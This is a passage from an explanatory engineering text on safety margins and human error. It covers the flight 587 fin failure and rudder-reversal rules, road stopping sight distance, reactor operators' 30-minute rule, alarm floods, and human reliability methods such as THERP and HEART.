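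Doorn and Hansson also argue that designers must protect people even from dangers that have no meaningful probability, and that a reserve of strength works whether or not anyone can say how likely the danger is. They conclude that safety factors are indispensable and that factors and probabilistic methods complement each other. Muller and Schmid took a similar view of airframes in 1978, writing that the factor still covered many contingencies and that reliability methods might be of limited use there.

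This seems right for unknown dangers of moderate size, such as slightly weak metal or a small mistake in the calculated load. It is much weaker for gross errors, which may be hard to put a probability on and too big for any practical factor to cover. Engineers can instead assume that somebody will make a specific gross error and design for the result. Before November 2001, aircraft designers had not done this for one use of the rudder.

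### American Airlines flight 587

An airliner's rudder is the hinged panel at the back of its tail fin that swings the nose left or right. Pilots need it mainly for landing in crosswinds and for keeping straight after an engine fails. On 12 November 2001 an Airbus A300-600 took off from New York's Kennedy airport behind a Boeing 747 and flew through the 747's turbulent wake twice. In the second encounter the first officer, who was flying, pushed the rudder fully right, left, right, left and right again in about seven seconds. With each reversal the aeroplane flew further sideways through the air. The tail fin broke off, and the crash killed all 260 people on board and five on the ground.

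The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, calculated the sideways bending load at the base of the fin. Airbus had tested a structurally identical fin to destruction in 1986, so the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004) could compare that load with the test result.

| | Bending load (million newton-metres) | Multiple of limit load |
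|---|---|---|
| Limit load | 0.86 | 1 |
| Ultimate load | 1.29 | 1.5 |
| Load that broke the test fin | 1.68 | 1.95 |
| Load when flight 587's fin broke | 1.58 to 1.84 | 1.83 to 2.14 |

The fin was about 30% stronger than the rules required and broke at roughly the load the test suggested. That extra strength had probably saved two earlier flights. In 1991 the crew of an Interflug A310 made repeated rudder reversals near Moscow, loading the fin to 1.55 times its limit load. In 1997 the fin of American Airlines flight 903, also an A300-600, reached at least 1.53 times limit load. Both aircraft landed. Flight 903's fin went back into service, and nearly five years later inspectors found hidden damage where it joined the fuselage.

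The factor of 1.5 had not failed in any of these cases, but engineers had applied it to a limit load that left out what the pilots did. The rule for rudder loads assumed that a pilot pushes the rudder fully one way, holds it while the aeroplane settles into a sideways angle, and then returns it to neutral. It did not include a push in the opposite direction, and pilots generally didn't know this. Flight 587 was flying below its manoeuvring speed. An American Airlines manager told investigators that most of the airline's pilots believed alternating full rudder could not damage the aeroplane below that speed, and an FAA handbook for pilots encouraged the same belief.

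### Pilot, training or rudder

The NTSB found that the first officer's "unnecessary and excessive" rudder inputs created the loads that broke the fin. If he had stopped at any point before it broke, the aeroplane would have straightened out by itself. A captain who flew with him on a Boeing 727 in 1997 recalled him responding to a brief wake encounter with rapid, alternating full rudder, which the captain had never seen another pilot do. The investigators thought he probably blamed the wake for motion that his own inputs were causing. That would make the reversals a mistake rather than a slip, since he would have meant each one as a correction.

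His training made that belief more likely. In an American Airlines simulator exercise, a wake rolled the aeroplane to 90 degrees of bank, and the simulator initially suppressed the effect of the controls. Pilots could learn from this that wakes are violent and large inputs do little. When the 727 captain questioned him, the first officer insisted that the airline's course had taught him to use the rudder that way.

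The aeroplane's design made the error easy to make. At 240 knots, the pedal reached its stop after about 30% of the travel needed on the ground, so a full input could feel like a partial one. The A300-600 also had the lightest pedal forces of any airliner the investigators compared. About 30 pounds was enough to reach the stop, and Airbus estimated the first officer pushed with up to 140 pounds.

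The trade publication AIN (2007) reported that American Airlines blamed the rudder and Airbus blamed the training. The NTSB listed both as contributing factors, and the majority of its members put the rudder first. Carol Carmody, joined by Richard Healing, wanted the training first, and argued that the rudder system had not been an issue in some 16 million hours of testing and operation until a pilot with this training flew it.

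The NTSB's figures weaken that argument. The 16 million hours appear to combine the A300-600 and the A310, so they include the Interflug flight, whose crew worked for a different airline. Airbus knew of six flights on these two models in which pilots used the rudder pedals and the fin exceeded its limit load. It knew of none in 9.8 million hours on the older A300B2/B4, whose pedals did not become as sensitive at speed. At the newer models' rate, the older one would have had three or four such flights. The numbers are small, and older aircraft may have recorded such events less reliably, but they suggest that the majority had good reason to put the rudder first. Studies the FAA reported on in 2011 also support this view. Many experienced pilots in them misused the rudder after wake encounters, and short pedal travel was the main cause of excessive pedal use.

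### Making designers assume the error

A rule the FAA adopted in 2022 requires the structure of new airliners with powered rudders to survive a pilot pushing a pedal fully, reversing it fully three times, each time at the worst moment, and then returning it to neutral. The rule took effect in January 2023, more than 21 years after the crash, although the FAA had been asking manufacturers to show something similar since the accident. The European regulator adopted its own version in 2018, which also covers aircraft with unpowered rudders.

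The FAA chose three reversals because manufacturers' data showed that the sideways angle, and so the load, hardly grows after the third. It treated the resulting load as an ultimate load because it considered multiple reversals rare, so designers do not multiply it by the 1.5 safety factor. A fin can therefore meet the rule with no strength to spare beyond that sequence.

Airbus and Textron Aviation asked the FAA to require only one reversal. They feared extra weight and thought better training would do more good. The FAA answered that reversals had continued after the industry changed its training and manuals. In 2008 an Air Canada crew made four and exceeded limit load by 29%. An FAA survey begun in 2006 also found that many pilots did not know to avoid reversals, even after specific training. As for weight, the FAA expected most manufacturers to comply through flight-control software.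 This is like preventing the doubled load in the earlier example instead of building a part that could survive it.

Airbus also asked to meet the requirement with a monitor that would warn pilots about inappropriate rudder use. The FAA refused, because reversals tend to happen when pilots are busy and startled, and it did not want to rely on them to react correctly to a warning. It had been more lenient with aircraft already in service. In 2012 it let operators of the A300-600 and A310 either change the rudder controls or install such a warning.

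## How much time people are given to react

A warning is useful only if the person who receives it has time to act on it. Spare time is therefore a safety margin, like extra strength in a beam. Engineers compare the time available before harm becomes unavoidable with the time a person needs to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and do it. If a tank will overflow in ten minutes and the operator needs six to find and close the valve, the margin is four minutes.

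Engineers can usually calculate the time available to react from physics, but they have to observe people to find the time needed. People vary a great deal, so designers normally plan for someone slower than average. They also have to decide when to start timing. Suppose a car ahead stops just as a driver looks down at a phone. The driver looks up two seconds later and brakes one second after that. The driver's reaction time is one second if measured from when the driver sees the car, and three if measured from when the car stops. Aircraft makers face the same choice when they assume how fast pilots will respond to a trim failure, as do carmakers when they expect drivers to take over from automation.

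### Stopping sight distance

On a road, the time available depends on how far ahead the driver can see. A hill crest or a bend can hide a stopped car. The stopping sight distance is the length of road a driver needs to stop, and engineers shape hills and bends so that drivers can see at least that far. Most US states take their values for this distance from *A Policy on Geometric Design of Highways and Streets* (2019), known as the Green Book, which is published by AASHTO, the association of state highway officials.

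The distance has two parts. While the driver reacts, the car continues at its original speed. One mile per hour is 1.47 feet per second, so a car travelling at V mph covers 1.47Vt feet in t seconds. Once the driver brakes, a car that slows at a steady rate a covers its speed squared divided by 2a, which works out at 1.075V²/a when V is in mph and a is in ft/s². The total is:

Stopping sight distance = 1.47Vt + 1.075V²/a

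The Green Book assumes a reaction time of 2.5 seconds and a deceleration of 11.2 ft/s², about a third of the acceleration of gravity. At 60 mph, a car therefore travels 220 feet while the driver reacts and 346 feet while braking, a total of 566 feet, which AASHTO rounds up to 570.

In *Acceleration, Deceleration, and Stopping Sight Distance Criteria for Geometric Design* (2024), Savolainen, Gates and colleagues proposed shorter stopping sight distances, which could make roads cheaper and quicker to build and less damaging to the surrounding land. They would reduce the assumed reaction time to 2.2 seconds and raise the assumed deceleration to 11.8 ft/s² on rural and high-speed roads. The distance at 60 mph would then fall to 522 feet, rounded to 525. On urban streets with design speeds of 45 mph or less, they would assume a deceleration of 15 ft/s², which would cut the distance at 45 mph from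 360 feet to 295.

The cut at 60 mph is only 8%, or about half a second of travel. But a braking car loses most of its speed in the last part of the stop, so even a small shortfall in distance matters. A driver who reacts in exactly 2.5 seconds and brakes at exactly 11.2 ft/s² needs 566 feet to stop. With 525 feet, the same driver would hit the obstacle at about 20 mph.

### How fast drivers react

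The current values come from field tests in the 1990s, with more than 50 drivers and 3,000 braking manoeuvres. According to a National Academies review, 2.5 seconds was the 90th percentile of reaction time in these tests, and 11.2 ft/s² was the 10th percentile of deceleration, which is cautious because most braking was harder. But *Speed and Sight Criteria for Geometric Design* (Savolainen, Donnell and Rosenow, 2025) cites a mean reaction time of 1.14 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.20 seconds from the same research. If those times followed a bell curve, the 90th percentile would be about 1.4 seconds, so 2.5 seconds looks more like a cautious choice than a measurement.

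Drivers take much longer to react when they are surprised. In the studies that Savolainen and colleagues list, drivers who knew they would have to brake took between 0.55 and 0.8 seconds on average, while drivers who did not know mostly took between 1 and 1.6 seconds. The drivers on test tracks knew they were being watched, and probably paid more attention than most people do in everyday driving.

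The new proposal is based on recordings of ordinary driving. In the US study SHRP 2, more than 3,400 volunteers made over five million trips in cars fitted with cameras and sensors. Savolainen and colleagues analysed 3,921 crashes and near-crashes from these trips and found a mean reaction time of 1.3 seconds and a 90th percentile of 2.2 seconds. An earlier draft, *Acceleration, Deceleration and Stopping Sight Distance Criteria for Geometric Design* (Savolainen, Gates and colleagues, 2023), reports 4,735 events but the same reaction times.

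They then simulated many stops, drawing a reaction time and a braking rate for each. At 60 mph, the average simulated driver needed 305 feet to stop and the 90th-percentile driver needed 458. About 3% needed more than the current 570 feet, and interpolating between their figures suggests that about 5% would need more than 525. A crash also requires an obstacle just beyond the crest when the driver comes over it and no room to swerve, so neither percentage is the chance of a crash.

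A few drivers are very slow to react. In a 2020 study by Cai and Savolainen of 159 drivers who met an unexpected hazard, the mean reaction time was 1.5 seconds and the 95th percentile was 8.4. At 60 mph, a driver who takes 8.4 seconds to react travels about 740 feet before braking, which is more than the stopping sight distance. National Academies' *Diagnostic Assessment and Countermeasure Selection* (2024) lists age, poor lighting, impairment and distraction among the factors that affect reaction time. Age alone rarely makes a driver that slow, and drivers who take 8.4 seconds are most likely not looking at the road. Like the crane driver's error of hooking up the wrong container, theirs is too large for any practical margin to cover. Allowing another half-second would help a driver who needs 2.7 seconds but not one who needs eight.

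### Whether to shorten the distance

The strongest evidence against the cut comes from the same SHRP 2 recordings. Wood and Zhang (2021), in *Evaluating Relationships between Perception-Reaction Times, Emergency Deceleration Rates, and Crash Outcomes*, matched each crash with a near-crash in similar conditions. Drivers who crashed had taken 0.487 seconds longer to react on average. Most of the recorded events are near-crashes (85% in their sample), so percentiles taken from the whole collection mostly describe drivers who reacted in time.

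Wood and Zhang also fitted formulas for the 90th-percentile reaction time and the 10th-percentile braking rate at each speed. This table compares the results at 60 mph.

| Basis | Reaction time (s) | Deceleration (ft/s²) | Distance (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Green Book | 2.5 | 11.2 | 566 |
| Proposal by Savolainen and colleagues | 2.2 | 11.8 | 522 |
| Wood and Zhang, near-crashes only | 2.5 | 11.1 | 569 |
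| Wood and Zhang, adjusted for crashes | 3.0 | 10.5 | 634 |

Wood and Zhang's near-crash formulas almost exactly reproduce the existing standard. Two differences in method probably explain much of the gap with the proposal. Wood and Zhang measure reaction time from the start of the event, which includes time before the driver has noticed anything, while the Green Book measures it from when the driver recognises the obstacle. They also use the average deceleration during braking, while Savolainen and colleagues use the maximum. The stopping formula assumes steady braking, so the average is the better match, and using the maximum makes the calculated distance too short.

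Wood and Zhang called the model very conservative, because it assumes that the obstacle is already there when the road comes into sight and that the driver can only brake. They also thought that building roads for crash-involved drivers might be prohibitively expensive. They did not conclude that roads should give drivers a longer view ahead.

Crash records partly support both sides. Savolainen and colleagues grouped stretches of freeway by the shortest distance a driver could see ahead on each one.

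| Shortest sight distance (ft) | Crashes | Crashes per million vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 495 | 104 | 0.43 |
| 570 | 15 | 0.37 |
| 645 | 20 | 0.21 |
| 730 | 31 | 0.26 |
| 820 | 43 | 0.29 |
| 910 | 18 | 0.27 |
| 1,010 | 80 | 0.25 |

The crash rate barely changes at sight distances above about 600 feet and is clearly higher below 500. For a 70 mph freeway, the proposal would reduce the sight distance from 730 feet to 675, where the rate is still nearly flat. At 65 mph it would fall from 645 feet to 600, closer to where the rate begins to rise, though 15 crashes are too few to locate that point exactly. The comparison also does not adjust for the bends and junctions that are often found where sight distance is short.

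On other roads the pattern is less clear. The crash rate was 0.85 where drivers could see no more than 155 feet, but that figure is based on eight crashes. The rate was 2.54 at about 250 feet, then fell to 1.97 at 730 and 0.83 at 1,010. Rosenow, an engineer at Minnesota's transport department, cites an older Texas study of 222 stretches of road, which found that limited sight distance had no effect on crashes where drivers could see more than 300 feet. He also notes that much of the world uses a reaction time of 2.0 seconds.

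Drivers often have more room than the standard implies. The Green Book assumes that the driver's eyes are 3.5 feet above the road and that the obstacle is 2 feet high, but most eyes and tail lights are higher. Savolainen and colleagues calculated that 99% of drivers could see at least 614 feet on a hill crest built for 60 mph. But their proposal would use up some of this reserve too, because it raises the assumed eye height to 3.75 feet. With both changes, the standard formula would require about 123 feet of curve for each percentage point of change in slope, nearly a fifth less than the 151 feet required now.

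The existing distances seem to contain some slack. *Revisiting the Design Parameters Related to Stopping Sight Distance* (Megat Johari, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), from the same research team, also describes current policy as relatively conservative. But the proposal assumes a quicker reaction, harder braking and a higher driver's eye together. Each change allows a sharper hill crest, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. An agency that accepted a reaction time of 2.2 seconds but kept the braking rate of 11.2 ft/s² would need 540 feet at 60 mph, and would avoid relying on the maximum braking rate. Where a junction or driveway lies beyond a crest, there is a good case for keeping the longer sight distance. For complicated locations, the Green Book already has a more generous measure, decision sight distance, which allows 3.0 to 9.1 seconds before the driver begins to manoeuvre.

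AASHTO has moved slowly. No committee had approved the changes when the researchers submitted their draft in June 2023. In February 2025 Rosenow reported that AASHTO's technical committee on geometric design had accepted them in concept and would discuss the details over the following weeks and months. An April 2026 agenda from West Virginia's highway agency, *Manuals Committee Meeting* (WVDOH, 2026), still described the 2018 Green Book as the current edition, so engineers there were still working with 2.5 seconds.

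### The 30-minute rule for reactors

A driver who sees a stopped car already knows what to do, but reactor operators may first have to work out which of many possible faults set off dozens of alarms, so regulators give them minutes to react. Under the 30-minute rule, a reactor's safety systems must start automatically after a fast-developing fault and keep the plant safe for about half an hour without human action. A safety analysis may rely on a credited action, a human action that prevents or limits an accident, only after that time.

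*Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, treats the number as a design principle rather than the result of a systematic study of how long operators need. Its purpose is to make engineers provide large enough automatic systems, such as a cooling-water tank that will not run low early in an accident. The reasoning is that people are most likely to err just after a fault begins, when they are under stress, surrounded by alarms and short of information.

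In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, automatic pumps began sending emergency cooling water into the reactor about two minutes after the first fault. The operators misread the signs and thought the system was too full, so they cut the flow back within five minutes, and part of the core melted.

ONR asks for a timeline of the fault and the crew's response. Suppose a pump fails and the control room gets the signal two minutes later. The crew needs 12 minutes to understand the fault and plan a response, so they are ready 14 minutes after the failure. A British analysis still cannot credit them with acting until 30 minutes after the signal, which is minute 32. If the task takes five minutes, they finish at minute 37, and the plant must stay safe without their action until then. If it would stay safe for only 25 minutes after the failure, the designer should automate the action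 or enlarge the tank to allow more time, even though the crew would probably finish with six minutes to spare. The 30 minutes is a minimum, so if the crew needs 40 minutes to diagnose the fault, the analysis has to allow 40.

The British rule, the version from the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) and the guidance of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) count the time people have to react from different points.

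| Version | Clock starts | Time before relying on operators |
|---|---|---|
| Britain (ONR) | When the operators get the signal that a safety system is needed | About 30 minutes |
| WENRA | When the fault begins | 30 minutes |
| IAEA | When someone or something detects the fault | Long enough to act; for example, 30 minutes in the control room and 60 elsewhere in the plant |

For many faults, the two half-hours start at nearly the same time. But if a slow leak went undetected by the instruments for 20 minutes, operators would have only ten minutes left under WENRA's half-hour and the full 30 under the British one. WENRA also requires that control-room staff get enough time to understand the situation, which should reduce the difference.

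Under the rule, operators may still start a safety system before it starts automatically, and they may step in if it fails. ONR says they should not be able to switch off or weaken a system that is working correctly while the plant's signals still show that it is needed. It makes sense to restrict stopping more than starting, because stopping a system unnecessarily can destroy the reactor, while an unnecessary start usually just costs money.

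Older plants sometimes depend on quicker human action. ONR judges these cases individually, and the owner has to explain why automation is not reasonably practicable. The alarm must be unmistakable, the action must be simple, and operators must practise it regularly and be able to see whether it worked. WENRA similarly wants early actions justified, written into procedures and rehearsed in a full simulator.

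ONR also accepts that half an hour can be far too long. A crane driver who hears an alarm is already at the controls, and the right response is always to stop the crane. At a chemical plant on a nuclear site, the right response may be to leave the building. The rule also does not apply to analyses of accidents more severe than those the plant was designed for, or to probabilistic assessments, which use realistic estimates of how long people take.

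The rule's main weakness is that designers can apply a round number without thinking about the particular task. Operators may fail even with 40 minutes if the display misleads them, and ONR warns inspectors that time may not be the main influence on performance. Still, if regulators let every plant argue for its own figure, many plants would propose optimistic ones, because assuming a faster response lets them use a smaller tank.

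### Alarms in process plants

Refineries, chemical works and offshore platforms have no equivalent half-hour. Their control rooms depend on alarms, which prompt an operator to act, and trips, which shut equipment down automatically if the operator does not. Foord notes in *Human factors result in alarms and trips failing* that the main industry guide, EEMUA 191, sets no minimum response time and that companies choose their own.

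Foord finds that engineers often set an alarm so close to the automatic trip that the operator has little chance to respond, and may still count the alarm as a separate layer of protection. If the level in a vessel rises by 1% a minute and the trip acts at 95%, an alarm at 93% gives the operator two minutes to respond, and one at 85% gives ten. But if the level often reaches 85% in normal running, the alarm will go off when nothing is wrong and operators will learn to ignore it. At BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005, a high-level alarm was set below the normal start-up level, so operators could not use it to recognize an abnormal level.

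Equipment also takes time to respond. A review at one power station found that very cold fluid could make a pipe brittle enough to break. The engineers added an automatic trip, but connected it to a motorised valve that took many minutes to close, although a pipe's wall can cool to the temperature of the fluid within seconds.

Operators may not have time to respond to every alarm when many arrive close together. Engineers use the term "alarm flood" for a burst of alarms that operators cannot keep up with. EEMUA 191 considers a long-term average of less than one alarm every five minutes manageable for one operator, and fewer than ten in the ten minutes after a major upset. It suggests giving about 5% of alarms high priority, 15% medium and 80% low, with around 20 additional alarms classed as critical.

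The standard example of alarms coming too fast for operators to handle is the 1994 explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, which injured 26 people. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. They had an average of 2.4 seconds per alarm, about the time the Green Book allows a driver to react to a single obstacle. The alarms came at roughly 25 times the rate that EEMUA considers manageable after an upset.

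Operators cannot read alarms at that speed, so they silence them. Foord describes people pressing "acknowledge all" or putting a sock in the horn. Priorities are supposed to show which alarm to answer first, but one Mediterranean gas platform had 6,000 alarms, of which 3,000 were top priority. A North Sea oil platform had 189 emergency alarms for two operators, while EEMUA's benchmark is about 20 per operator.

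Having too few staff, like having too many alarms, can leave operators without enough time to react. When a lorry shuttle caught fire in the Channel Tunnel in 1996, the control room had only enough staff for normal running, and they could not carry out all the emergency steps in time. They were also required to check first that the alarm was not false, which delayed the warning to the train's driver. The investigators recommended removing that step and improving the staffing and the alarm system.

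The cheapest remedy is usually to have fewer alarms. Under EEMUA's guide every alarm should have a defined response, so a signal that needs no response should not be an alarm. Foord reports that nuclear submarines have only about 30 alarms, each for something that could kill people or sink the boat, and that navies class the thousands of other deviations as warnings. Training is also an obvious gap. Foord writes that companies almost always say they have high alarm rates when asked, but almost always admit that they don't train operators for a flood.

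## Estimating how often people fail

An operator who has enough time to answer an alarm may still do the wrong thing, or nothing. To compare that risk with the risk of a pump failing, engineers estimate a human error probability, like the one-in-1,000 rate assumed earlier for the crane driver. Where records exist, it is a simple ratio:

Human error probability = errors ÷ opportunities for error

If operators turned the wrong switch six times in 2,000 attempts, the estimated probability of that error is 0.003. The number of attempts is usually harder to find than the number of errors, and Fitts and Jones's survey of pilots' errors lacked it. For rare emergencies, engineers may have neither number.

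Human reliability analysis estimates the probability of human error from the available evidence. *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) gives a range from 0.00001 for the most reliable actions to 1 for certain failure, with skilled actions usually between 0.001 and 0.01. It also cites a 2009 review that counted 39 methods. The two best known are THERP and HEART.

### THERP

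The psychologist Alan Swain presented the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction in 1962. Swain's group at Sandia Laboratories in New Mexico gathered its early data mainly to support the assembly of nuclear weapons, and later adapted the method to power stations for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

Suppose an alarm tells a control-room operator to shut a valve while a colleague looks on. With illustrative probabilities, an analyst using THERP would work like this:

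1. **Break the task into steps.** The operator has to follow the right line of the procedure and then turn the right switch in a row of similar ones.
2. **Look up a probability for each step.** The analyst takes 0.003 for skipping the line and 0.005 for turning the wrong switch.
3. **Adjust for the conditions.** Stress, poor labels and inexperience all raise the figures. If stress doubles both, they become 0.006 and 0.010.
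4. **Draw an event tree.** The tree forks into success and failure at each step, and the analyst multiplies along the branches. The chance that both steps go right is 0.994 × 0.990, or 0.984, which leaves a 0.016 chance that at least one goes wrong.
5. **Allow for recovery.** The colleague may notice the error in time. If the colleague would miss one error in ten, the chance of an uncorrected error is 0.0016.

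The last step assumes that the two people fail independently, but the colleague may trust the operator or may have misread the same display. THERP calls this dependence and sorts it into five levels. In the table, N is the chance that the colleague would miss the error when working independently, here 0.1.

| Dependence | Chance that the colleague misses the error | With N = 0.1 | Uncorrected error |
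|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.10 | 0.0016 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 0.145 | 0.0023 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 0.23 | 0.0036 |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 0.55 | 0.0088 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.016 |

The colleague's check reduces the risk tenfold at the top of the table and doesn't reduce it at all at the bottom. The analyst chooses the level by judging how closely the two people work together, so the choice can matter more than any figure from the handbook.

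Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, tell analysts to finish by proposing changes to the system and repeating the analysis. They thought the error probabilities were adequate for comparing equipment, procedures and practices within a plant, and for "gross comparisons among plants".

### HEART

Jerry Williams proposed the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique in 1985 as a quicker method. The analyst does not have to break the task into steps. Instead, the analyst picks the closest match from nine generic types of task, each with a nominal error rate, and then picks the conditions that make errors more likely from a list of 38. Every condition has a maximum multiplier, and the analyst judges what proportion of the maximum applies, from 0 to 1. The formula is:

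Human error probability = nominal rate × the product, over all conditions, of [(multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1]

Suppose an operator has to switch a plant to a different state by following a procedure, a type of task with a nominal error rate of 0.003. The operator has rarely seen the situation before, is somewhat short of time and keeps having to answer the phone.

| Condition | Maximum multiplier | Proportion | Resulting factor |
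|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity | 17 | 0.2 | 16 × 0.2 + 1 = 4.2 |
| Shortage of time | 11 | 0.3 | 10 × 0.3 + 1 = 4.0 |
| Distraction | 4 | 0.5 | 3 × 0.5 + 1 = 2.5 |

The three factors multiply to 42, so the probability of failure is 0.003 × 42 = 0.126, or about one in eight attempts. Dividing this probability by one of the factors gives the probability without that condition.

| Change to the task | New probability |
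|---|---|
| Remove the distraction | 0.050 |
| Remove the shortage of time | 0.032 |
| Remove the unfamiliarity | 0.030 |
| Remove both unfamiliarity and shortage of time | 0.0075 |

Removing the unfamiliarity helps most, but its lead over removing the time shortage is much too small to rely on, so a manager could reasonably choose between them on other grounds. Simulator practice makes the situation familiar, but the skill fades and new staff have to learn it. An earlier alarm or a larger tank gives every operator more time but costs more initially. Either remedy helps much more than silencing the phone, although distraction has the highest proportion of the three conditions.

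The result depends heavily on the proportions. Doubling those for unfamiliarity and time, to 0.4 and 0.6, would raise it from 0.126 to 0.39. If all three conditions applied in full, the formula would give 2.2, which is impossible for a probability, so analysts cap the answer at 1. Multiplying the factors also assumes that the conditions do not affect each other, although a person who is short of time is probably easier to distract.

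Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, checked the multipliers against later research. They reviewed some 25,000 papers and other sources and found 180 that had usable error data, at least ten participants per condition, and participants who resembled the working population. They kept the multipliers for 32 of the 38 conditions, including unfamiliarity and shortage of time, and raised the other six. For example, high emotional stress went from 1.3 to 2, and inconsistent displays and procedures from 1.2 to 3. They also added two conditions, distraction at 4 and time of day at 2.4, since people are least reliable at about three in the morning.

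This support is weaker than it sounds, because Williams was reviewing his own method and the 32 include conditions on which the search found nothing new. One of these, a conflict between short-term and long-term goals, has had no systematic research. The new multiplier for having an unnecessary person on a team rests largely on one study, in which learner drivers were 1.29 times as likely to fail their test with another person present. Still, a review of this size could have found serious errors in the main multipliers, and it found none.

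### Counting on an operator to answer an alarm

Chemical companies often use a simpler method, layer of protection analysis. The analyst estimates how often an event that could cause an accident occurs, then multiplies by the chance that each independent safeguard fails when needed. Analysts usually assign an operator's response to an alarm a failure probability of 0.1, which lowers the estimated risk tenfold, if the alarm leaves enough time to act.

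Suppose the level controller on a solvent tank sticks once in ten years. An alarm then prompts the operator to stop the inflow. If the operator doesn't, an automatic shut-off should, but it fails one time in 100.

0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

The tank overflows once in 10,000 years. If the company's limit is once in 100,000, it needs another factor of ten, and the easiest way to get it on paper is to claim that the operator fails only one time in 100. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, the British Health and Safety Executive's guidance for inspectors, treats an alarm that a company counts on for more than a tenfold reduction in risk as a safety instrumented system, which must meet a much stricter standard. The allowed failure rate also has to cover the sensor, the alarm and the valve, not just the operator. The operator in the HEART example, who fails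 one time in eight, would not justify even a tenfold reduction.

The calculation goes wrong if the same person appears in it twice. Suppose the usual cause of overfilling is an operator who starts filling the tank, gets called away and forgets it, again once in ten years. Multiplying by 0.1 for the alarm response gives the same comfortable 0.0001. But whatever made the operator forget the tank, such as a crisis elsewhere on the site, may also keep the operator from hearing the alarm or acting on it. With THERP's high dependence, the chance of missing the alarm is 0.55 and the tank overflows about once in 1,800 years. The usual rule is stricter and gives the operator's response no credit at all:

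0.1 per year × 0.01 = 0.001 per year

This is once in 1,000 years, ten times as often as the first estimate. A second operator could restore the credit, but only if they receive the alarm separately and are free to act on it. The same logic applies to equipment. If a stuck sensor causes the overfilling and also feeds the alarm, the alarm will not sound.

### Comparing predictions with real crews

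For decades analysts had little direct evidence of whether their estimates were right. NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) describes the first major attempt to test them. Fourteen licensed reactor crews worked through accident scenarios in a full-scale control-room simulator in Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts produced 14 sets of predictions for 15 possible failures without knowing the results, and the researchers who analysed the crews' performance did not know the predictions.

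Some accidents involved a burst tube in a steam generator, where the reactor's hot water boils a separate supply of water. In others, the steam generators lost their water supply and the crew had to cool the reactor directly by opening relief valves and pumping in water. The researchers ran easy and hard versions of each. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance*, a later paper on the same experiments, lists the failures.

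| Task | Crews that failed |
|---|---|
| Find and isolate the leaking steam generator | 1 of 14 |
| The same, with the radiation readings that reveal the leak not working | 7 of 14 |
| Close a backup valve within five minutes when a relief valve leaks and its indicator shows "open" | 0 of 7 |
| The same, with the indicator wrongly showing "closed" | 7 of 7 |
| Start direct cooling before the steam generators run dry | 0 of 10 |
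| The same, with two of three level gauges stuck too high | 7 of 10 |
| Start direct cooling within 25 minutes after they run dry, having missed the earlier chance | 0 of 7 |

(The NRC's summary gives no failures for the first task, so the two accounts disagree by one crew.)

The analysts' estimates were least accurate for the hardest tasks. One team estimated a failure probability of 0.025 for the task with the false "closed" indication. If that were right and the crews were independent, the chance of all seven failing would be about one in 160 billion. Another team estimated 0.02 for the leak with the missing radiation readings, which half the crews failed. Both teams used ASEP, a shortened version of THERP that Swain designed to give cautious estimates, and both assumed that crews no longer needed to diagnose anything once they were following the emergency procedures. In the simulator,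 crews interpreted readings and made decisions all the way through the procedures.

The teams' estimates also differed by up to a factor of 100 for the burst tube and about 10 for the loss of water, even after the highest and lowest estimates for each task were excluded. No method was consistently cautious or optimistic, although regulators often assume that a simple method will give safely high figures. Together, the predictions ranked the four hardest burst-tube tasks correctly, but individual teams often did not.

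Assuming dependence between attempts caused errors in the other direction. Most teams reasoned that a crew that had failed to start direct cooling in time was more likely to fail again, and their estimates for the second attempt were too high. In the easy version of the accident, this reasoning raised one team's estimate from 0.058 to 0.19. In the hard version, all seven crews that missed the first chance succeeded at the second. By then they had new information, more time and perhaps a clearer sense of urgency. In THERP's terms, the analysts had considered what stayed the same, such as the crew and the procedure, but missed these changes.

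HEART's ranking was among the best on the burst-tube tasks, but it did less well on the loss of water. Bell and Williams say that validation studies broadly support the method, and the study they cite is the burst-tube phase.

*The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016), a follow-up, used four crews and nine teams of analysts. More than one team applied each method, to separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. All four crews failed the hardest task, and most teams underestimated its difficulty. Every team correctly identified the easiest task, a standard tube leak with two to three hours to respond, but their estimates of its failure probability differed by a factor of up to about 1,000.

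Neither study could test the small probabilities that most safety cases depend on. If 14 crews all succeed, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.13. To show with 95% confidence that a rate is below 0.001, researchers would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure. The tasks were also harder than usual, and the researchers often set stricter deadlines than those in a normal risk assessment, so the crews' failure rates don't apply to ordinary plant operation.

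### Better data and the NRC's new method

In *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a draft by NRC staff, Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra say that many older methods of human reliability analysis lacked a strong basis in data, and that the resulting uncertainty is sometimes large enough to affect regulatory decisions. To address this, they gathered error rates from reactors, simulators, laboratory experiments and other industries into 27 tables. The NRC issued the collection in January 2025.

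Simulators are also producing more data. The NRC's SACADA database collects records of how crews perform in routine training, and could eventually supply thousands of attempts at common tasks. IAPSAM's *Human Reliability Analysis Data Workshop Agenda* (2024), from the international association for probabilistic safety assessment, lists similar work in Korea, Japan and Norway. Some of this work addresses the replacement of dials and switches with screens in many control rooms, which older tables cannot account for. *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024) examines how that change affects human reliability. A weakness of all simulator data is that crews expect something to go wrong, which may improve their performance, since drivers who expect to brake react faster than drivers who don't.

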